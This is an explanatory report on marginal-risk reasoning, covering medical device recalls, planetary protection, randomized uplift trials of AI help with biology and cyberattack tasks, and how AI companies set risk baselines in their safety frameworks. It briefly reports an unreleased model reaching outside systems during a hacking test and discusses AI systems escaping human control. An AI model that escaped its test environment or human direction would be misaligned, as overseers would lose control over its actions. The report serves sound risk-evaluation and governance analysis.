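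A companion study covered 35,176 devices the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% were recalled in one of the two more serious classes, and only 6.1% of those cited a predicate that had itself been recalled. MedTech Dive reports that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. We would expect the opposite if long use of the same predicate were the main danger.

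Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists the DePuy hip recall as only Class II, so a study limited to Class I recalls would miss the best-known failure of the 510(k) route.

### Why regulators keep these rules

Comparison is useful when nobody can measure the absolute risk. STRMTG considers a purely numerical safety case unsuitable for a whole transport system, because too many interacting factors affect the result. Engineers can still check whether a new tram has the same brakes and signals as one that has run safely for years. Similarly, a syringe maker that changes the plunger's shape probably does not need to repeat every clinical study of syringes.

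Premarket approval, the stricter route for medical devices, does not guarantee safety either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.3 times the rate for the most serious recalls. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so this is not a fair comparison of the two routes, but it shows that clinical data miss many problems.

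Serious recalls are rare for many ordinary devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) had been recalled, and only 11, or 0.3%, had a Class I recall. Demanding a full clinical trial for every such device would be wasteful. The case for comparison is weaker for new kinds of implant, where a fault may take years to appear and surgeons can correct it only by operating again.

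In 2018 the FDA considered discouraging predicates more than ten years old. It decided against this after public comments, because an old implant may have decades of safety data, while newer software may have better protection against hackers. Its 2023 draft guidance instead recommends choosing a predicate that the FDA cleared using well-established test methods, that performs at least as well as expected, and that has no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

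This would have steered DePuy away from using the three discontinued hips for comparison, but the guidance is not binding and does not change the legal test. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists it as "under construction", along with guidance on the evidence that implants need.

### Natural contamination between planets

Planetary protection is the effort to prevent spacecraft from carrying life from one world to another. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and harm to the Earth from material brought back. Mission planners have often tried to meet this requirement by limiting the probability of contamination. For Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean beneath its ice, the usual limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per mission of putting a living microbe into the ocean.

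In *Infecting Other Worlds* (2001), the planetary scientists Richard Greenberg and Randall Tufts proposed a *natural contamination standard* instead. Asteroid impacts throw rocks from one planet to another, and some of those rocks may carry living microbes. Greenberg and Tufts argued that exploration does no harm if people are much less likely to infect another planet than nature is. This standard takes the small-addition form and has the advantage of basing the limit on a natural rate instead of a round number.

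To apply the standard, mission planners need to know the natural rate and choose a period over which to measure it. Suppose living microbes reach a planet naturally once every million years on average, and a mission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of delivering them. The mission's chance is a hundred times the natural chance in a single year. Over ten million years, microbes would arrive naturally about ten times, and the mission would add 0.001% to that. The standard therefore permits or forbids the same mission depending on the period chosen.

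The natural rate also differs greatly between worlds. Mars is close to the Earth, and rocks travel between them fairly often. Europa is much farther away and has almost no atmosphere to slow an arriving rock, so very few microbes could survive the trip. A standard based on this rate would be much stricter for Europa than for Mars.

People have used the same reasoning to argue that samples from Mars would be safe to bring to Earth. Collectors have found several hundred Martian meteorites, and many more must have fallen unseen. In 2000 the engineer Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for human missions to Mars, argued that if Martian microbes could harm us, they would already have arrived. The same year, geologists reported that the inside of one Martian meteorite had stayed below about 40 °C throughout its journey, which is some evidence that microbes could survive the trip.

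The US National Research Council (NRC), which advised the government on science, rejected this argument in *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions* (2009). It accepted that Martian meteorites have caused no known harm in modern times. But nobody knows whether any carried living microbes, so the Earth may never have been exposed to any. The NRC also could not rule out harmful effects in the distant past. A Martian microbe that disrupted ocean life two billion years ago might have left no trace that geologists would recognise.

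The meteorite record is reassuring only if Mars has life that can survive the journey to Earth in a meteorite. If Martian life exists but dies on the way, every meteorite has arrived sterile, and a spacecraft could bring the first living Martian microbes to Earth. The equivalent fraction f would then be zero, however many meteorites had fallen.

A spacecraft would probably bring Martian material to Earth more gently than an impact does. An impact violent enough to throw a rock off Mars would shatter most soft rocks, so nearly all known Martian meteorites come from hard volcanic rock. A sample mission would look for soft sediments that once lay under water, because they are the most likely to preserve signs of life. Most meteorites also spend hundreds of thousands of years or longer exposed to radiation in space, while a sealed container could return in a year or two.

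These differences do not show that Martian samples are dangerous, and the NRC thought the risk of harm was low. But it could not show that the risk was zero, so it recommended that laboratories keep the samples sealed and treat them as hazardous until tests proved otherwise. In 2012 a European expert group proposed an absolute limit, under which a mission must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle larger than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre.

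## Trials that compare AI with internet search

Researchers can test the claim that an AI model adds little to internet search, whereas no experiment could safely test whether a collider would destroy the Earth. In an *uplift trial*, they assign volunteers at random to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI, and give everyone the same task. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. In trials about misuse, the task is a harmless stand-in for a step towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

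People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or better with computers than people who don't, and might do better even if the AI were useless. With random assignment, only chance can put more of these people in one group than the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, although a trial may find that AI makes no difference or makes people do worse.

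The first well-known studies tested people on written answers or plans. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither rise was *statistically significant*, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large more than 5% of the time. The research institute RAND asked people to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. The models in both studies are now obsolete.

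*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had worked on such trials and who described 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Three of these studies will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons, so the public results may not be typical.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of practical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

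Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and knew what they had to achieve, but nobody told them how to do it. Seventy-six people could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours' training in using AI beforehand, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each one came from.

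The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial found no significant effect.

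Most of the other results favoured AI slightly. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

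Because so few people had finished the core tasks, the researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence. This estimate uses more data than the main result does, but the researchers chose the method after they knew how the trial had gone, so it deserves some caution.

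The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made mistakes in a task that required exact genetic sequences, and a novice may not be able to spot such mistakes.

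A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a more positive result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day exercise with bacteria for ten employees with no laboratory experience. Three of the five people with AI completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. This is very weak evidence of uplift, because if AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time.

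Romero-Severson and colleagues called their study a pilot, and argued that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people instead of aiming for statistical significance. While designing the study, for example, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

### What a null result leaves open

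Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only nine people did, so the trial had low *power*, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing (raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%), a trial of this size would have detected a significant difference only about 36% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial would have needed about 300 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

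Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. The trial did not rule out that ratio, which lies inside its confidence interval. But they overestimated how many people would finish. Their forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would complete the core tasks, and only four did. The trial showed that novices with mid-2025 AI usually failed, so it is better evidence about absolute risk than about marginal risk.

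*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a strict standard for new claims that AI has an effect, which is that chance alone should produce such a result less than 0.5% of the time. This would reduce false alarms in a young field, but it would also make real effects easier to miss. Missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm when the effect is help with a biological weapon.

A modest ratio can matter a great deal when the harm is extreme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices a year seriously attempt a biological attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a success would kill a million people. That gives 0.01 expected successes and 10,000 expected deaths a year. The table shows the effect of multiplying each person's chance by each of three figures from the Active Site trial.

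| Ratio from the trial | Expected successes a year | Change in expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (main result) | 0.0079 | −2,100 |
| 1.42 (all tasks combined) | 0.0142 | +4,200 |
| 2.62 (upper limit) | 0.0262 | +16,200 |

The trial found "no significant difference", but its results are compatible with all three rows, so they do not show whether AI would prevent 2,100 expected deaths a year or cause 16,200. The example also relies on the untested assumption that a ratio measured where about one novice in 15 succeeds would still hold where one in 10,000 does.

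AI might also change the number of attempts. A trial cannot measure this, because the researchers recruit and pay the participants. If AI led three times as many people to try and multiplied each person's chance of success by 2.62, the expected number of successes would be almost eight times as high.

There is a hint of such an effect in a cybersecurity trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each exercise. They thought this early help gave them some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both.

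The Active Site tasks also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of five independent stages by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. The trial's three core tasks showed no sign of this compounding, as the combined ratio estimated with the statistical model was 1.32. But a real project would have more stages, and AI might help more with some of them than with laboratory work. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on the others.

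### How trials correct benchmarks

Before the Active Site trial, much of the evidence about AI and biology came from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions that a model answers without a human user. One of the trial's authors described its lessons in an account for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and noted that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in their own specialities. People in the trial's AI group could use o3, but most of them still failed.

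Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 participants were given difficult biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for some of them.

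However, 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an incorrect one, so they rise faster than accuracy does. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large effect.

The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

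In one virology exercise, participants scored no better with AI (0.53 on average) than without it (0.58). Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search, which is where AI would have helped. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

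The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Both this figure and the rise in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found are above 2.62, the upper limit of Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task. The participants and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that AI helps novices much more with planning laboratory work than with doing it.

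Trials can also reduce disagreement about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed after they saw the Active Site results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They seem to have expected other obstacles to limit the danger even if AI made novices much better at laboratory work.

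The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's figures for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But a company can rerun a benchmark on every new model, while a trial needs new volunteers each time. This trial took four people more than a year to set up, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. When the results came out in February 2026, the models it had started with were at least eight months old.

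Users can also get better at using AI. Someone from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from AI on a task, but could succeed at it after six months of learning how to use AI. A trial measures what people can do with a model now, but a company deciding whether to release it needs to know what they will be able to do with it over the following years.

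The METR account proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that companies rely on in between. This could work if a company can add safeguards to a model after release, but it would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot recall the copies.

### Experts and teams

AI may add more risk by helping experts than by helping novices, even if it raises the experts' chances of success by a smaller proportion. Suppose that ten experts attempt an attack each year, in addition to the 100 novices in the earlier example, and that each expert has a 1 in 100 chance of success. Raising the experts' chances by a fifth would add 0.02 expected successes a year, while multiplying the novices' chances by 2.62 would add 0.016.

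Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to decide which of an attacker's characteristics their volunteers should share. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these tests, warns that employees of AI companies may have more technical skill than many of the people they stand in for. It also warns evaluators not to overstate the results of small studies.

AI companies have run several trials with experts. In April 2026 Anthropic published one in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 kinds of critical error, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

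| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

Six other biologists had only the internet, and their plans were significantly worse than those of the Mythos Preview group. So this trial did find uplift, although even the best plan contained two critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable. An expert might find and correct some of these errors in the laboratory, but the trial tested only written plans.

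The trials in the table are also hard to compare with one another. Biologists made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but this does not necessarily mean that the newer model was less useful, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had only three days.

In June 2026 Anthropic described an exercise with its next model, Claude Mythos 5, in which six two-person teams planned how to protect a crop from a disease. Each team had a biologist and a person skilled in using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Every team had AI, so the exercise could not measure how large that advantage would have been without it.

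The same system card reports that five teams of non-experts tried to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Five teams are too few to show that the chance of success is low. If each team had a 45% chance of producing a sound plan, all five would still fail 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the result excludes only success rates above 45%.

Anthropic later concluded that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a new chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that this conclusion depended mostly on tests with human participants. Those tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

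### When search already includes AI

Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their ordinary results, so researchers have to take steps to keep AI out of an "internet-only" group. Active Site blocked AI tools and summaries on participants' devices and on the network. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search setting that leaves out the summaries.

A trial whose control group uses an internet without AI measures how much AI adds to that internet, not how much a new model adds to the tools people already have. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, 18% when they also have AI summaries and older models, and 20% with the newest model. The newest model doubles the success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only about a tenth compared with the existing AI tools. Both figures are correct, so a reported uplift means little unless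 readers know which tools the control group had.

Keeping AI away from the control group is also hard. The control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but anyone with a phone can use an AI model. If some of the control group secretly use one, the uplift will look smaller than it is. For example, if the true success rates are 20% with AI and 10% without, and a fifth of the control group cheat, that group's rate rises to 12% and the ratio of the two rates falls from 2 to about 1.7. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

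Expectations can also affect the results, because participants know whether they have AI. Those who do may expect it to help and so try harder or persist longer. Researchers can hide which group each participant was in from the people who mark the work, as Active Site did, but they have no placebo to give the participants without AI.

### When the model works without a user

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model, which can be less than the model achieves by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 0.25 on one test of molecular biology, while the best model alone scored 0.49. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, and they may sometimes have rejected correct ones. In Anthropic's virology trial, however, biologists with Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors as the model made alone.

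In May 2026, Aguirre and colleagues reported a cybersecurity trial in which 157 participants, half of them with access to AI models from 2025, attempted three complete simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The models' safeguards may have reduced how much AI helped, since half of the people with AI had at least one request refused.

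The trial measured only what people achieved with AI, so it does not show what the same models could have done alone. An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory work, so a capable enough model could carry out every step without a user.

Internet search is the wrong baseline for a model that acts alone. The small-addition form of the argument needs a baseline that already causes some of the same harm, but a search engine doesn't break into computer systems on its own. It would make more sense to compare the model with the people an attacker would otherwise have to hire. Skilled hackers are scarce and expensive, and they may refuse the job or report it. If a model could do the same work cheaply, its main effect might be that many more people could afford attacks.

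In biology, by contrast, people still have to do the laboratory work, and trials with human participants will remain useful for as long as that is true.

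## How AI companies choose the baseline

AI companies use different baselines when they assess their models, and the same model can look dangerous against one and harmless against another. The idea of measuring only the risk a model adds spread partly through a debate about *open models*, which anyone can download and run. A company that releases an open model cannot monitor how people use it or take back the copies, so critics wanted to know before release what harm it might do.

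### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that much of the debate about open models lacked a comparison. Researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, called one MIT study "a cautionary tale" because it did not compare open models with web search or with closed models, which people can use only through the company's service.

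Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
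6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checks seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps for assessing the risk added by open models, and finds six of them incomplete. The six may still be correct, but by themselves they could not show either that open models had increased the risk or that open models were safe.

One of their own examples was fake sexual images of real people. Such images were common before open models, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 of them with older tools. Open models still made the problem considerably worse, because people with no expertise could use versions adapted to depict a particular person, and could run many of the models on a phone or laptop. The small-addition argument fails here even though the baseline already included a lot of harm.

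Kapoor and colleagues judged that tools for finding security flaws in software posed a low marginal risk, partly because defenders could use them too. Their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders needs rechecking. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was tightening its controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a hacking test.

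The framework has limits that its creators acknowledge. It does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and it cannot assess a danger that nobody has thought of, since the first step is to identify the threat. It also does not specify the baseline. An assessor may compare an open model with older technology, with closed models or with a hypothetical restricted release, so two careful assessors could follow all six steps and reach different conclusions.

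*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an amount of harm, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

### Before AI or after it

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two types. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that companies did not consistently say which type they used.

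Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some catastrophe was 1% in 2023. A company builds a model that would have raised it to 1.6% then. But a competitor has already released a similar model, so the chance is 1.6% today, and the new model would raise it to only 1.7%. The marginal risk is 0.6 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and 0.1 against the post-AI one. If the company's limit is 0.5 points, it can release the model only if it uses the post-AI baseline.

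The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the trade-off between the two approaches. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful company while less careful ones continue. In the example, the company would lose a product by holding the model back, and the yearly risk would fall by only 0.1 points. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI.

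A moving baseline can lead to what the forum calls "risk creep". If ten companies in turn each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, it rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, even though none of them has come near its limit. A careless company can also raise the baseline for everyone else with a single release.

Even a fixed baseline does not cap total risk if companies assess each model alone. Five models that would each have added 0.4 points of risk to the world of 2023 would all pass a limit of 0.5, though together they might add two points. Alaga and Chen therefore recommend that, in addition to labelling clearly, companies be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which requires someone to estimate it.

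A company using a post-AI baseline must also decide whether to include its own earlier models. If it does, it can add a little risk with each release and never count the risk it added in earlier ones, much as makers of artificial hips could compare each new design with the previous one.

Companies have also mixed the two types. According to the forum, in June 2025 Anthropic compared a model's dangerous abilities with a fixed 2023 baseline, but took competitors into account when deciding which safeguards to require. Meta counted only outcomes that people could not achieve with any existing tool, including other leading models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reported in April 2026 that developers still used various baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Two companies that both report a low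 marginal risk may therefore mean different things.

### What companies wrote about their competitors

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will handle the most severe risks. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

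| Company | Role of other companies' models in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards in a similar case, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
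| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to "existing tools", which might include other models |

Anthropic had broadened its clause over time. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

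The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's unprotected model. The stated reason is that such a model would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk" with OpenAI's own safeguards. Before lowering them, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the model existed and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, share information to support it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

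The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would keep OpenAI's standards from falling below those of the weakest developer, but would let them fall almost that far. If every other company adopted the same rule, one careless developer could lower the rest of the industry's standards almost to its own.

If two models could each help someone cause the same catastrophe, neither is critical under a literal reading of Meta's definition, because the catastrophe might still happen through the other model. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

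Companies would also struggle to establish the facts that these clauses depend on. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them, because testing for dangerous abilities is slow and uncertain. Judging a competitor's model from outside would be harder still. Competitors may exaggerate what their models can do, and they have good reasons to keep some safeguards secret. Exaggeration, secrecy and commercial pressure all make a company more likely to conclude wrongly that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with less protection.

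### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic explains that the old policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to plan for.

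In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument for safety at each danger threshold, but says it cannot promise to follow all these recommendations alone.

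Williams and Freund describe this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic is about to build a model that could automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic must match or exceed their protections. The policy has no similar commitment for the situation Anthropic expects, in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

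Anthropic has also made it harder for itself to rely on marginal risk without disclosing it. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide.

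The fixed baseline remains only in one of Anthropic's thresholds, which a model reaches if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. To decide whether a team would otherwise need such a specialist, Anthropic imagines a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Older models from any company therefore cannot make a new one look harmless by this test, though they can still affect how Anthropic responds to it.

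Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. They came to see it more favourably because they think the old exception had already made the promise conditional, and that using it would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company to admit that it will not stop alone. But they expect a report that the risk is unacceptable to attract far less attention than a pause would, and they note that Anthropic still largely judges itself. The policy also sets no level of absolute risk at which the company must stop regardless of what its competitors do.

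OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and in May 2026 added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In August, eWeek reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version of the protocols omitted that line, but still described the recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

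The European Union's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act, treats safeguards against theft separately from other safeguards. Williams and colleagues read it as letting companies compare themselves with open models when they decide how well to protect a model from theft. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. They found it less clear whether companies could use the same comparison to weaken other safeguards. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks, based mainly on the Code, with a section on "similarly safe or safer models". That wording suggests a comparison with a model already considered safe, as in the European railway rules. This is a much better test than a comparison with the least careful competitor.

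### When matching a competitor adds no misuse

The argument for lowering safeguards is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a refusal from another company's model may achieve nothing. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold, assuming the two models are equally capable.

- Attackers know that the less protected model exists and can help them.
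- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two conditions questionable. A model's dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge, and an attacker may use the best-known model. Switching between two chatbots is usually easy, but running an open model can take expensive hardware and some skill. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and someone may be able to combine them.

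An invented example shows how much this matters. A hundred people want help with an attack, and each person who gets help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Company A's model helps anyone who asks, while company B's refuses. Seventy of the hundred know about A's model and can use it, and the other thirty know only about B's.

With B's safeguards in place, seventy people get help, and the expected number of successful attacks is 0.07. If B removes its safeguards because A has none, all hundred get help and the number rises to 0.1, a 43% increase. If the seventy can also combine the two models, raising their chance of success to 1.5 in 1,000, the expected number becomes 0.135, almost twice the original.

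If everyone knew of company A's model, could use it and gained nothing extra from company B's, removing B's safeguards would add no attacks at first. It could still do harm later, because A might improve its own safeguards after an incident or because a government forced it to. That improvement would protect everyone immediately if B still had its safeguards, but if B had dropped them, attackers would still have help until B restored them. This reasoning does not apply if A's model is open, because copies would remain in circulation whatever A did.

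### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents are different because nobody sets out to find the most dangerous model. A chatbot that sometimes gives harmful medical advice, or encourages a suicidal user, does more damage the more people use it. A second company that lowers its safeguards exposes its own users to the same danger. Total harm would stay the same only if all those users would otherwise have used the first company's chatbot just as often.

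Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The analogy is fair for accidents, since a crash at one airline doesn't make another's aircraft safer. It is weaker for misuse, because a determined attacker can choose between models.

Each additional AI system adds another chance of loss of control, in which a system escapes human direction and causes a catastrophe. If two companies each run a system with a 1% chance of this, and the two risks are independent, the chance that neither system fails is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1.99%, almost double the risk from one system alone.

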